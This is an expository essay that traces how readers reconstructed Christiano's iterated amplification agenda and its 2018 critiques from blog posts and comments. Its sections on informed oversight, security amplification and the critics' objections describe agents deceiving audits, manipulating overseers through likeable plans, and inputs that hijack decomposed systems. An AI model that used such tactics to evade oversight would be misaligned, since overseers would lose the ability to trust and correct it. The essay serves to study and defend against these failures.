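# Reconstructing alignment agendas from blog posts, talks and comment threads

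## Two research agendas without a single authoritative text

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Researchers in the field organise much of their work into agendas. An agenda is a research programme with a goal, a proposed method, the claims on which the method depends and a list of open problems. Some agendas have a canonical statement, meaning one text that the proponents accept as saying what the agenda claims. Two influential agendas grew up without one: iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed, and shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed. The founders published their ideas piecemeal, in blog posts, interviews and replies to commenters, while their views were still changing. Anyone who wanted the whole had to put it together from the pieces, and the resulting account is a reconstruction. (Forum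 users often call it a "distillation", but in iterated amplification that word names a step of training.)

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), by Alex Zhu, shows how hard this reconstruction could be. Zhu wrote it to clear up common misunderstandings of Christiano's plan, which had at first confused him very much too. He discussed his confusions with other readers and asked Christiano for clarification many times, and most of his answers end with references to the posts they draw on. Even so, Zhu says in a note added near the top that earlier drafts contained serious errors, which Christiano asked him to correct. Christiano had no major disagreement with the final version and endorsed it as a reasonable representation of his views, though he might have put many small points differently.

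Zhu does not list the errors, so readers of the FAQ cannot tell which misreadings had tempted him. Other readers were struggling too. *Iterated Amplification*, an index page on the web forum LessWrong, lists an April 2018 post titled *My confusions with Paul's Agenda*. As late as August 2020, Chi Nguyen published *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, which takes an estimated 39 minutes to read.

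### What a critic needs

To criticise an agenda fairly, a critic needs to know what it claims, who made the claim and when, and what would make it false. A canonical statement includes all of this, but scattered sources vary in how much of it they include.

*Preface to the sequence on iterated amplification* (Christiano, 2018) bases iterated amplification on a few "key hopes" and explains what would follow if all of them panned out. This helps a critic, because the argument as stated needs every one of them. But *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano's introduction to the same collection of posts, says that the intuitions behind the scheme may matter more than the scheme itself and are considerably more informal. A critic who shows that the scheme fails may therefore leave the intuitions unrefuted, and it is hard to say in advance what would count against an informal intuition.

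Dates can also be misleading. LessWrong dates Christiano's posts *Humans Consulting HCH* and *Corrigibility* to 25 and 27 November 2018, but Zhu had already cited both on 1 July. The November dates must be when the forum republished the older texts. A reader who relied on those dates could conclude that Christiano wrote the posts in reply to Zhu.

Zhu warns that unless he indicates otherwise, the FAQ contains "my own views of Paul's views", so a critic who quotes the FAQ is quoting Zhu. It is less clear who is responsible for the definition of shard theory that a newcomer is likely to meet first. That definition appears on LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page, which a pseudonymous user last edited in January 2026, more than three years after Turner's main posts on the subject.

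### Reinforcement learning, reward and the overseer

Both agendas are about systems that learn. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They set up a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the outputs score better on some measure. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly works out which small change to each parameter would improve the score and makes those changes.

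In reinforcement learning the score depends on what the system does. Take a program that steers a mouse through a maze. At each step the network receives the mouse's situation and assigns a probability to every possible move, and the program picks a move accordingly. If the mouse reaches the cheese, the run earns a reward of 1, otherwise 0. After the run, one of the simplest algorithms changes the network's parameters θ, for every move along the way, by

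Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to move a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and α is a small constant that sets the step size. The last term, the gradient, is the direction in parameter space that makes the move more probable. So a positive reward strengthens the computations that led to the move, a negative one weakens them, and a reward of zero leaves them unchanged. Reward, in this sense, is a number in the training procedure, and the formula doesn't require the mouse to perceive it or want it.

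A line of code can supply the reward R for a maze, but a person or another AI system must judge a legal brief or a research plan. Alignment researchers call that judge the overseer. An overseer who cannot follow what the AI has done may give bad work a high reward, and applying the formula will then strengthen whatever produced that work. This danger grows as the AI becomes more capable than the overseer.

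Christiano worked on how to supply R. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then joined OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, according to Filan's (2021) introduction to a podcast interview with him. He now directs the Alignment Research Center and, according to MATS's *Paul Christiano*, advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST. He proposes strengthening the overseer along with the AI. A human who consults many copies of the current AI can judge more than a human alone (amplification). A new model then learns to reproduce that team's work faster (distillation), and the cycle repeats with the new model. In his preface, Christiano hopes that at every point a team of the smartest agents trained so far would be a suitable overseer for a slightly smarter successor. He called the proposal a research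 programme rather than a worked-out solution, but also the most concrete framework then available for aligning powerful machine learning systems.

In posts from 2022 onwards, Turner and Pope proposed that the small changes to θ during training build up shards in the network. Shards are sets of computations that past reward has strengthened, that activate in certain contexts and that influence the agent's decisions. According to the definition at LessWrong, reinforcement makes a shard more likely to activate again in similar situations, in biological networks as well as artificial ones. The name "shard theory" therefore covers an account of reinforcement learning, a theory of where human values come from and an approach to alignment. An objection to the psychology may not affect the machine learning claims, so a critic has to find out which parts the founders would defend together.

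### Where the claims appeared

Christiano published most of his early writing on his agenda on his own blog, ai-alignment.com. He later recommended his collected sequence to readers who wanted something more structured, which suggests that the blog was hard to follow. His vocabulary was also an obstacle for readers. *Iterated amplification*, a page on Issa Rice's personal wiki, lists at least twenty terms that Christiano frequently used, including "informed oversight", "ALBA", "benign" and "optimization daemons".

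The agenda was discussed largely on LessWrong and, from late 2018, on the AI Alignment Forum. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, described the Forum as a hub for technical alignment research, which his team had built partly to help newcomers get started. The two sites share a database. According to the Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, updated in 2021, about 50 to 100 members could post there without review, everything they posted also appeared on LessWrong, and several hundred researchers had by then contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments.

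The administrators preferred a forum to journals because it offered immediate publication, rating by many readers and easy linking. Their rule of thumb was that anything a researcher would bring up at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab belonged there. They also hoped that the forum would serve as the "archive and library of the field". These aims are hard to reconcile, because people at a workshop try out half-formed ideas without having to square them with what they said last year, while a reader in an archive expects to learn what the author's position was. In a survey of 34 early users during the forum's trial period, clearer explanations and summaries of existing research scored 3.7 out of 5, against 4.4 for new theoretical work and 4.2 for new work on machine learning. Summaries were in reasonable demand, at least in this tiny sample, but a researcher with a free week had more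 reason to write something new.

Both agendas also led to academic papers, which LessWrong indexes alongside the posts. Each paper reports experiments relevant to only part of its agenda, so the informal sources are still essential for the rest.

A blog post can change after publication. Dai, a persistent questioner of Christiano's approach, gave an example in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, probably in 2017. Rereading a post of Christiano's from March 2016, he noticed an inserted sentence about one of the open problems: "By the end of 2016 this problem no longer seems like the most serious." This could mean either that the problem had come to look easier or that other problems had come to look harder. Dai inferred from the context that Christiano meant the second, and so now thought the whole approach harder than he had before. He then alerted someone whose essay had tentatively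 given a 75% probability that research of Christiano's kind looked more promising than the rival programme of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano had marked his insertion, and Dai would not have noticed an unmarked one. LessWrong later introduced a revision history, at first only for the posts of two edited books.

Comments are also limited because each one answers a particular person. In the spring of 2021, Christiano invited readers to ask him anything in *AMA*, and the thread grew to 144 comments, with questions that ranged from his best critics to the economic signs of an AI takeover. An answer in such a thread carries over the question's assumptions, and the author may never have meant it as a general statement, but it can still be important. Some time after March 2021, a reader commenting on Christiano's preface asked whether anyone was still pursuing iterated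 amplification, and Christiano replied by describing the method's limits and the successor he had devised. The preface itself still had its 2018 text, so someone who read only that would have missed this.

Talks and interviews have the advantage of a fixed date and an identified speaker. But a talk leaves time for little more than the central idea, which for iterated amplification is the cycle of amplification and distillation. Zhu says people often mistake this cycle for the entire plan, leaving out the checks meant to keep each new model safe. Talks may have spread that misconception, since a short summary would naturally produce it, but this is a guess. Interviews allow more detail, and the transcript of Filan's 2023 conversation with Pope about shard theory is a 93-minute read by LessWrong's estimate. Filan's questions determine the order and emphasis, though, and a claim he does not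 ask about may not come up.

Private conversation is the hardest source to recover, and this affects the record of criticism as much as that of exposition. Dai complained that several people, some of them at MIRI, had apparently examined Christiano's approach without writing down their objections. He worried that each had found different difficulties and judged them tolerable, unaware of how many the others had found. He estimated that the approach had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. He also noted that Christiano seemed to be the only person working on it who could answer critics. He still considered it one of the most promising approaches, but thought it had been debated too little for anyone to rank it above MIRI's.

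The reading list on the EA Forum's *Paul Christiano* page gives an idea of what a newcomer faced. It has the 2021 question-and-answer thread, a list of recommended readings, Nguyen's account of her own understanding, a podcast, and two lists by Issa Rice, one of Christiano's discussions with Dai and one of his discussions with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI.

Judging how well reconstruction worked means, in part, comparing what readers assembled with what the founders later confirmed, corrected or abandoned. It also means deciding who may correct a reconstruction. This was simple for Zhu, because Christiano was willing to read his drafts and still held the views Zhu was trying to describe. It is harder when a founder has changed his mind or stopped answering, or when later practitioners, the people who develop and test an agenda under its name, have evidence that its founders lacked.

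## Christiano's posts on iterated amplification up to early 2018

Several of Christiano's republished posts end with their original date. He posted the definition of HCH on 29 January 2016, a method for making AI agents more reliable on 20 October 2016, and an account of the whole training cycle on 19 March 2017. Cross-references help date the others. In the October 2016 post, for example, Christiano mentions "a recent post" on capability amplification and his code for a procedure called ALBA, so both existed by then.

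Christiano lists 41 posts in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, an index on the website Arbital. The list includes posts on approval-directed agents and HCH but none on ALBA, strong HCH or amplification, so the index probably predates those ideas. The posts on strong HCH, security amplification, informed oversight and corrigibility are harder to date. Zhu refers to posts on all four topics in his FAQ, so Christiano had written them by 1 July 2018.

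### From approval to HCH

One of the earlier posts describes approval-directed agents, which developers train to take whatever action their overseer would rate most highly, rather than to pursue a goal. Zhu, in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, compares this rating to a score from 1 to 5 that a person might give after seeing the AI act. The approach is attractive because a crude model of the overseer may be good enough. Human values are hard to learn in detail, but even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they would disapprove of an AI that killed or manipulated its user. An AI with a roughly correct model would ask the user what to do, and the answers would keep it acting as the user wants.

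Everything still depends on the overseer's judgement. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", describes a better judge than an unaided person. Christiano called it the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he thought it had plenty of problems. (Yudkowsky suggested the recursive acronym.)

Imagine a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. In symbols,

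HCH(q) = H(q, HCH)

The answer to a question q is whatever the human H says after putting any questions he likes to HCH.

Nobody can build an infinite regress, so Christiano also defined versions that a real algorithm could run. HCHᴾ is a prediction algorithm P's guess at what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Max-HCHᴬ is the output of a reinforcement learning algorithm A that tries to get the best rating from a person who has consulted max-HCHᴬ. Neither system can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano didn't know whether either could match its algorithm, but guessed that max-HCHᴬ probably could and HCHᴾ probably couldn't. He also thought that a more guarded person would make the system less capable but more likely to serve that person's interests.

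Even this short post exists in more than one version. In Arbital's undated *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano calls the prospects for HCHᴾ "much dicier", where the forum text has "probably can't". In a passage found only in the Arbital text, he contrasts max-HCHᴬ with an AI that maximises the score HCH itself would give. He thought such an AI much more likely to act well, but conventional methods can't train it because nobody can supply scores from an infinite tree of people. He identified this AI with "abstract approval-direction", which he discusses in another post. Readers of the forum text alone have to infer how HCH grew out of the work on approval.

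### Weak and strong HCH

Zhu calls the version defined above weak HCH. A person receives a question, may ask fresh copies of themselves subquestions, and replies after receiving the answers. Each copy sees only its own question and keeps no memory after replying.

Ought, a research organisation that gathered data on how people break down tasks, gives a simple example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A worker with 15 minutes has to multiply 351 by 5019. She can ask one copy of herself for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019, receive 1,505,700 and 255,969, and add them to get 1,761,669. In a practical system, every worker has a budget of further calls and gives part of it to each copy she consults. HCH is the limiting case in which the budget is unbounded.

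In a forum comment, Christiano guessed that a tree with ten levels, ten subquestions per person and a day per step might be enough for people who knew no calculus to reach general relativity. A full tree of that size would take about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. His questioner was doubtful, since one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. Christiano had also said that the model might need to be strengthened with pointers, which are a step towards strong HCH.

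A pointer is a short label that stands for something else. A worker with 15 minutes can't read a list of a million numbers, but she can pass on a label for the list and ask another copy to sort half of it. In strong HCH, labels can also stand for copies. A copy persists after replying, so the person who consulted it can send it follow-up questions or give its label to someone else. Zhu describes strong HCH as weak HCH plus direct communication between the copies and a shared external memory. With these additions, the copies could carry out any computation a general-purpose computer can.

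In Zhu's account, the copies read and write a shared memory, so one copy can change what a distant copy later sees. Ought's account avoids such changes. Its labels @1, @2 and @3 stand for successive states of the same agent, and a new message leaves the old states intact. This makes it easy to describe each worker's job, which is to return whatever is most helpful to the agent that asked. Ought also argues that subquestions and pointers to data are enough for universal computation, even without follow-up messages. So it isn't obvious which feature gives strong HCH its extra power.

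The change may also have a drawback. If the AI is already more capable than the human, the human might do best to hand the whole question to one long-lived copy and keep prompting it. Nobody would then split the problem into parts, and the human would contribute little. A reader raised this worry in a comment on the republished post of March 2017. The post doesn't mention the difference between weak and strong HCH, which the reader had noticed through a link to another post.

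Christiano used the name HCH for both the weak and strong forms. By July 2018, according to Zhu, most people took it to mean the weak form, but Christiano now meant the strong form by it. An objection to one form may not apply to the other. Zhu concedes that weak HCH would struggle to design a rocket if the human at its base knew no calculus, because the copies have nowhere to store what they learn. That is a good objection to the January 2016 definition, but strong HCH has a memory. One commenter was confused even about the weak form. He concluded that all of his realistic examples of weak HCH were really examples of strong HCH, and he couldn't reconcile Zhu's branching tree with another reader's explanation, which seemed to allow only a chain of questions.

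### ALBA and capability amplification

Christiano published code on GitHub for a training procedure called ALBA. In slides for a talk, Christiano (2017) presented it as a way of bootstrapping reward functions, in which each trained agent helps produce the reward for the next. He wanted an "aligned analog" of model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns what to do without using an explicit model of the world to plan. More broadly, he hoped to produce an aligned version of whatever AI methods turned out to work. If the aligned versions lagged behind, developers would be tempted to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI would gain influence.

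Bootstrapping needs some way to turn a weak agent into a stronger overseer. Christiano treated this as a separate problem, which he called capability amplification. The obvious approach is to let a person consult the agent many times before deciding. His criterion for success was that, ideally, every agent the learning algorithm could produce would be reachable from a trivial starting point. One agent is reachable from another if a chain of agents connects them, each no better than the amplified version of the agent before it. If amplification gets stuck at some level of ability, more rounds of training won't help.

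### Reliability and security amplification

Consulting many copies also raises the chance of error. Suppose each copy behaves badly 1% of the time and one bad copy is enough to ruin the result. A person who consults ten copies then gets a bad result 9.6% of the time. If a new agent learns to reproduce that person's results, consulting ten copies of it gives a bad result about 63% of the time. In his October 2016 post, Christiano looked for a way to bring the error rate back down, which he called reliability amplification.

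Zhu gives the example of an agent that answers a question correctly 80% of the time. If the question has a yes or no answer and three copies of the agent make independent errors, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. A majority vote among them is therefore right 89.6% of the time. A vote among three such groups is right 97.0% of the time, and one more round, using 27 answers in all, raises this to 99.7%. In general, each round changes an error rate of ε to 3ε² − 2ε³, which is lower whenever ε is below one half.

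This result doesn't hold when errors are correlated. Copies of one trained network have the same parameters and will tend to make the same mistakes. If the three always agree, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single copy. An agent that is right 80% of the time on average can also be usually wrong on some questions. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 35% of the time on the rest. Voting raises accuracy on the easier questions to 99.3% but lowers it on the hard ones to 28.2%, so overall accuracy rises only to 81.5%.

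A commenter on the republished post made much the same objection. Christiano explained that he counted an agent as benign only if it was benign on every input. Reliability amplification was for a process that occasionally produces a bad agent, and security amplification was for an agent that fails on particular inputs. Zhu's illustration is about answering a question correctly, so it doesn't show this distinction.

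Christiano's own procedure was more complicated than a majority vote, because most real tasks have many acceptable answers. Three agents talk, each proposes an action, and each votes for every proposal it approves of. The scheme fails if two of the three are adversarial, but this is rare for small ε. If only one is adversarial, the other two have to recognise each other's proposals as good. In Christiano's example of how this can fail, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the agents with good answers have no way to agree, so the error rate never falls below 1%. The agents also need roughly equal abilities, since one malicious superintelligence would probably get its way against two friendly humans. Arguing also leaves the agents less time to work on the problem.

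So reliability costs capability, and capability costs reliability. Suppose a round of capability amplification gains Δ′ in capability and multiplies the error rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification loses Δ in capability and divides the error rate by R. Alternating the two makes progress only if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

The capability gained for each unit of reliability lost has to exceed the capability given up to restore that unit. Christiano thought this "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". He added the voting scheme to the ALBA code and moved one of its problems from a list headed "FIXME: will fail" to another headed "TODO: needs improvement".

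Security amplification aims to shrink the set of inputs that make a system go wrong. One such input might be a strangely compelling argument that turns a group of agents against the user's wishes. Having more copies of an agent vote is unlikely to help, because every copy reads the same argument. Meta-execution, which by March 2017 was Christiano's preferred approach to capability amplification, suggests a defence. A team works out what a single worker would have done next, starting with only labels for the parts of the input. Ought explains that if the full input would have caused a worker to malfunction, the team may be able to avoid the malfunction by examining the input piece by piece.

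### The full cycle in March 2017

On 19 March 2017 Christiano brought these parts together in a post on "benign model-free RL", which he hoped would be much clearer than his post on ALBA. He called an agent benign if it optimises in accordance with our preferences. He now treated ALBA as one implementation of a more general strategy, which he thought was much more important. Both the old name and the later one stayed in use. In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a summary, which MIRI (2018) published that May. In it he named "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" as the texts describing the approach.

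With H for the human and A[n] for the agent after n rounds, the cycle is

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

1. **Starting point.** Developers use the judgements of a benign human expert to train a first agent, A[0], which is less capable than the expert but much faster. If A[0] is not benign, the argument fails before the first round.
2. **Amplification.** H and many copies of A[n] go in. H might have an hour for a task and consult A[n] thousands of times. A slow and expensive decision comes out, ideally much better than A[n] could reach alone. Alignment can fail here even if every copy means well. In an example of Zhu's, one group of agents wants to increase YouTube's revenue and proposes increasing the number of views. Another group takes on that subgoal without understanding its purpose and counts every view three times.
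3. **Distillation.** The amplified team's judgement, a set of tasks and a learning algorithm go in. The team supplies rewards or examples, and a new agent A[n+1] comes out that runs about as fast as A[n]. It can do roughly what the team can do and the algorithm can learn. Alignment can fail here if the team rewards work whose flaws it can't see, or if the agent behaves well in training and badly in situations that training didn't cover.
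4. **Repetition.** A[n+1] takes the place of A[n], and the cycle begins again.

Christiano called the third step "reward learning + robustness" in this post, but it is called "distillation" in later texts. The new agent should be more capable than the old one but less capable than the team that judges it, so amplification must add more capability than distillation loses. If distillation were perfect, A[1] would answer as H does with help from A[0], A[2] would answer as H does with help from A[1], and so on, with the answers approaching those of HCH. Zhu warns, however, that a distilled agent need not think like a tree of people, even if its answers resemble HCH's.

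Christiano made two claims about the construction, neither of them yet formal. The first was that all the agents are benign. He found this plausible by induction, since if one agent is benign and both steps preserve that property, the next agent is benign too. The second was that the final agent matches the best performance the same learning algorithms could otherwise achieve.

Christiano also wanted it to add little overhead. His formula was a + b × c, where a is the slowdown from training for safety, b is the number of calls to the overseer for each call to the agent, and c is how many times more resources an overseer call uses than an agent call. He said he'd be happy with 10% + 0.01% × 1000, or 20%. Training a separate agent in each of N rounds would multiply the training time by N, so he suggested using a single agent that would help define its own reward while it trained. But such an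 agent might manipulate the reward, which would then encourage further manipulation. Consulting an older version of the agent would help, but it would bring back some of the separate rounds.

Christiano saw a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" that this basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art model-free agents. His biggest technical doubt was whether anyone could make trained agents robust enough to avoid malign behaviour in general. The strategy did not cover systems that plan extensively with a model of the world, and he expected them to be an obstacle.

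### Informed oversight

An overseer can be more capable than an agent and still not know how the agent produced its work. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. In the solution Zhu describes, the agent learns to answer questions about why it acted as it did, to any level of detail. The amplified team picks some actions at random, examines the explanations thoroughly and penalizes the agent severely if it finds signs of subversion. Zhu compares this to tax audits, which can deter fraud even if they are rare.

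If the team's audits always catch deception, an agent does better to be honest when p × L > (1 − p) × g, where p is the probability of an audit, L is the agent's loss if caught and g is its gain from undetected deception. If the team audits one case in a hundred, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain. But if the team can't recognise the deception during an audit, no penalty is large enough. The calculation also assumes that the agent weighs up future rewards, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee.

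Zhu admits that nothing guarantees the agent's explanations will match its real reasoning. He hopes that honesty will be the easiest way to earn reward, since a lying agent has to keep a detailed story consistent under questioning. In July 2018 he called getting comprehensible explanations a major open problem, and said it was the part of the agenda Christiano was working on most.

### From benign agents to corrigible ones

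Christiano himself pointed out a weakness in his inductive argument of March 2017. An agent may be benign only with high probability, and the chance of error may grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

By July 2018 the induction aimed to guarantee a different property. Zhu considers an overseer who delegates to a well-meaning assistant, who delegates to another, and so on. A hundred layers down, the last assistant will probably have a badly distorted idea of what the overseer cares about. He therefore says the induction ultimately aims to guarantee something closer to alignment plus extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough, rather than alignment itself. Zhu says Christiano usually called this corrigibility, a word other researchers often use for narrower behaviour, such as respecting an off switch.

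In his post on corrigibility, Christiano argued that a benign agent that attends to its overseer's short-term preferences will be corrigible if the overseer wants it to be, because an agent that wasn't corrigible enough would be mistaken about one of those preferences. He also claimed that a sufficiently corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible over time, so developers can aim for a "broad basin of attraction" rather than a narrow target. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes the central step of this argument. An agent with a distorted version of the overseer's preferences will probably pass the distortion on, because agents prefer to build others that share their preferences. A corrigible agent, however, prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even where its own are still wrong.

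Suppose each round of training adds a distortion of 1%. If nothing removes it, the total reaches 100% after a hundred rounds. If each agent instead removes half of the distortion it inherited, and training then adds another 1%, the total never exceeds 2%.

Christiano had intuitions for such self-correction but no proof. He thought corrigibility has a simple core that people could easily impart to a powerful AI, and that somewhat corrigible agents want to become more corrigible. According to Zhu, he accepted that corrigibility might be impossible to learn safely or might not be robust, either of which would make him far more pessimistic about the whole agenda. The agenda also still needed reliability and security amplification, since an agent that malfunctions on a strange input doesn't stay corrigible.

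A critic who shows that small misalignments build up over many rounds has a strong case against the March 2017 argument. To defeat the later argument, the critic would have to show that the corrections fail, perhaps because agents can't detect their own distortions.

In the table below, "by" marks the date of the earliest dated text that mentions an idea, so the idea itself may be older.

| Date | Idea | Claim | Later revision |
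|---|---|---|---|
| Probably before October 2016 | Approval-directed agents | An AI can safely aim for its overseer's approval of each action | HCH and amplification strengthen the overseer |
| 29 January 2016 | HCH (weak) | A tree of people asking and answering questions is the best precise model of enlightened judgement | By July 2018 Christiano used "HCH" for the strong form |
| Between 29 January 2016 and 1 July 2018 | Strong HCH | Copies also exchange messages and keep a memory | Took over the name "HCH" |
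| By 20 October 2016 | ALBA | Each agent can help produce the reward for the next | March 2017: only one implementation of a general strategy |
| Shortly before 20 October 2016 | Capability amplification | A person consulting many copies of an agent decides better than the agent | October 2016: the simple version multiplies errors |
| 20 October 2016 | Reliability amplification | Agents that deliberate and vote can lower the error rate | A later comment leaves failures on particular inputs to security amplification |
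| 19 March 2017 | Benign model-free RL | By induction, every agent in the sequence is benign | By July 2018 the induction was on corrigibility |
| By 1 July 2018 | Security amplification | A system can shrink the set of inputs that break it | Still an open problem in July 2018 |
| By 1 July 2018 | Informed oversight | An overseer needs to know how an agent produced its work | Still an open problem in July 2018 |
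| By 1 July 2018 | Corrigibility | Corrigible agents correct small errors in themselves and their successors | Christiano still wanted a deeper understanding of it in July 2018 |

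## Critics and expositors reassemble iterated amplification in 2018

Early in 2018 Christiano offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018) he asked readers to post a link to any relevant argument, paper or experiment by 20 April, including work they had already published. He warned that the contest would not be fair. He wrote that his ideas "have not been articulated clearly", so even if they were totally wrong-headed, it might be hard to explain why.

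Christiano already knew of plenty of problems, so critics had to do more than find one to win. He wanted them to work through the plausible responses and show that the natural fixes keep failing. One reader asked how anyone could show that no fix exists, and whether it would take a mathematical proof. Christiano doubted that a proof would convince him by itself, because a critic has so much freedom in how to formalize an informal problem. He gave three examples of informal arguments that had changed his mind. One was an earlier comment by the same reader, which had made him lower his goals for security amplification, the attempt to shrink the set of inputs that break a system.

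He also listed ways the approach might fail, which critics would otherwise have had to gather from separate posts. Some parts of human thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person but impossible to split up. Amplification might magnify certain errors. Corrigibility, the disposition to keep helping the overseer and stay correctable, might be incoherent, too hard to learn or lost during amplification. Informed oversight might be impossible even if amplification worked well.

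Christiano expected to have little time for replies. He hoped that other proponents would eventually join a broader discussion, which would have addressed Dai's earlier complaint that only Christiano seemed able to answer critics.

### The prize-winning objections

Christiano gave $5,000 to Dai, $3,000 to Eric Langlois and $2,000 to William Saunders. All three had written about the consequences of choosing how much of a problem to show any single overseer.

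Judging from Christiano's description, Saunders's entry was *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018). Saunders had revised his picture of the approach after reading recent blog posts and the discussions around them, and he found Dai's comments particularly useful. He thought other readers could easily miss the same revision, so he discussed separately what Christiano claims the method can accomplish and what the overseer does in it. He warned that he was only summarising what he thought Christiano meant.

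Saunders distinguished two versions of the scheme by how much the overseer sees. A high-bandwidth overseer sees a large input whole, such as a page to translate. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only a small piece of it. One commenter later gave a figure of less than 100 bits, about a dozen characters of plain text. Such a small piece leaves little room for a strange argument that might turn the overseer against the user. But somebody has to work out in advance how to split every task, and the split can be unsafe. Suppose an overseer divides "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" The result is an action optimised for a rough model of the user's values, which could be badly wrong.

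Christiano counted this entry as a clarification rather than a new observation, and said it explained a constraint that would make people less optimistic about his scheme. The scheme had apparently appealed to readers partly because they had not noticed the constraint.

Dai objected that splitting up a task loses some of a person's knowledge. His winning post was apparently *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (Dai, 2018), published on 1 April. A good translator knows far more than she can put into words. That knowledge is stored in the connections of her brain, and she can use it only when she sees whole sentences in context, so most of her skill is useless if she sees one word at a time. Dai suggested that a person's grasp of corrigibility may be similar, because people apply it while working out what a request means. Learning it in small pieces would then produce an "overly literal overseer"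 without common sense or independent judgement about what the user wants and needs.

Dai thought enough amplification might get around this problem by letting the AI learn about language and corrigibility from outside sources instead of relying on its own poor abilities. In a later comment thread Christiano, judging by the content, credited Dai with a tight argument that amplification can't recover a skill that exists only in a person's trained responses to full-sized inputs, and has to learn it again from scratch. Christiano considered this acceptable, since he had never expected amplification to preserve what a person had learned about the world. He needed it to arrive at a good policy for handling new data. It was still an open question whether a tree of people with small inputs would arrive at one.

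Langlois argued that small inputs may not even provide the security that was meant to justify them. Meta-execution, Christiano's preferred way of splitting tasks, can in principle carry out any computation, and Langlois suspected that any version useful enough to answer general questions could do so in practice. If so, some input could make the system run an attacker's program even though no individual worker saw anything harmful. He compared this to return-oriented programming, where a hacker can't alter a program's code but can influence the order in which its existing fragments run, and those fragments are often enough to build any program. Langlois also credited Saunders with the point that workers who see only small pieces may find it harder to notice an attack.

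Showing each overseer a lot of information exposes it to manipulation, but showing it only a little may remove its common sense and still leave the whole system open to attack. Christiano had asked for proof that every setting in between fails. None of the winners provided it, but defenders of iterated amplification now had to say how much an overseer would see.

Langlois's prize-winning comment also contained an objection that was not part of the award. If the final agent shares the human's values, he argued, every earlier agent must contain those values at least implicitly, so developers might as well extract them at the start and train a powerful agent on them directly. A reader replied, with a link to Saunders's post, that in the low-bandwidth version the first agent can't possibly learn the human's values. It learns corrigibility and works out some user's values much later. Langlois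 then repeated his argument with "corrigibility" in place of "values". The next reply agreed that amplification would be unnecessary if anyone could train a fast, corrigible agent without starting from a more powerful corrigible one, so the objection now depended on whether that was possible.

### Armstrong's critique and the missing concept

By 30 March 2018 Stuart Armstrong had published *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (Armstrong, 2018). He based his understanding of the method mainly on one post, a summary by Ajeya Cotra that did not mention corrigibility. Zhu later recommended the same summary as an introduction.

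Armstrong's main objection was that nobody can "preserve" alignment from one agent to the next, because alignment depends on circumstances. A spam filter, for example, may serve its user well only as long as it can't influence which messages people send. Armstrong accepted that some process could probably keep a successor agent A[n+1] aligned on the tasks T[n] given to its predecessor A[n], using the policies P[n] open to that predecessor. But developers want the successor for harder tasks, T[n+1], and it will have more policies to choose from, P[n+1], so good behaviour under the old conditions doesn't guarantee good behaviour under the new ones.

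Armstrong also described how manipulation could arise without anyone intending it. If the human asks several copies of an agent for a plan and stops the others as soon as one offers a plan she likes, distillation will train a successor that quickly produces plans she likes. After a few more rounds, he thought, the agents would be extremely good at manipulating her, and she would be relying on the same agents to detect the problem.

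Dai replied in a comment that corrigibility was central to the scheme. An agent with slightly wrong values may have a reason to manipulate people into accepting them, while intuitively it would take a larger error in corrigibility to cause the same behaviour. But Dai said this advantage might turn out to be a mirage once people looked more closely.

Armstrong consulted Christiano's own posts and responded on 10 April with *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018), which argued that outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires the AI to work out what humans value, the problem corrigibility was supposed to avoid. Christiano replied that if there is a useful concept of this kind, it "has definitely not been pinned down yet", and that nobody had a training method they believed would ensure it. Both now agreed that there was a gap, though Christiano was more hopeful of filling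 it. The argument about likeable plans also still holds after Dai's correction, because selection for such plans would affect corrigible agents too, and only an overseer able to spot manipulation could counter it.

Part of the dispute concerned the method's purpose. Armstrong said he would have written a very different post if people had presented it as a modest boost to human ability, usable for perhaps ten rounds, that would help researchers solve the harder problems. A commenter who had spent a few months working with Ought, the organisation testing task decomposition, replied that this was one of the main ideas there. The commenter also said they still understood the theory quite a bit less than Christiano did, and called Armstrong's post basically the first serious critique they had seen.

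### Yudkowsky's free variables

Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) draws on his long conversations with Christiano. It is an almost unedited summary from 16 March, with Christiano's replies printed at the relevant points. For a description of the approach, Yudkowsky pointed to Christiano's post on ALBA and to Cotra's summary. He warned that he might be attacking a straw version of the proposal. He saw many "free variables" in it. Whenever he raised an objection, Christiano's answer dealt with part of it but seemed to make other difficulties worse, and Yudkowsky could find no single set of choices under which the whole scheme worked.

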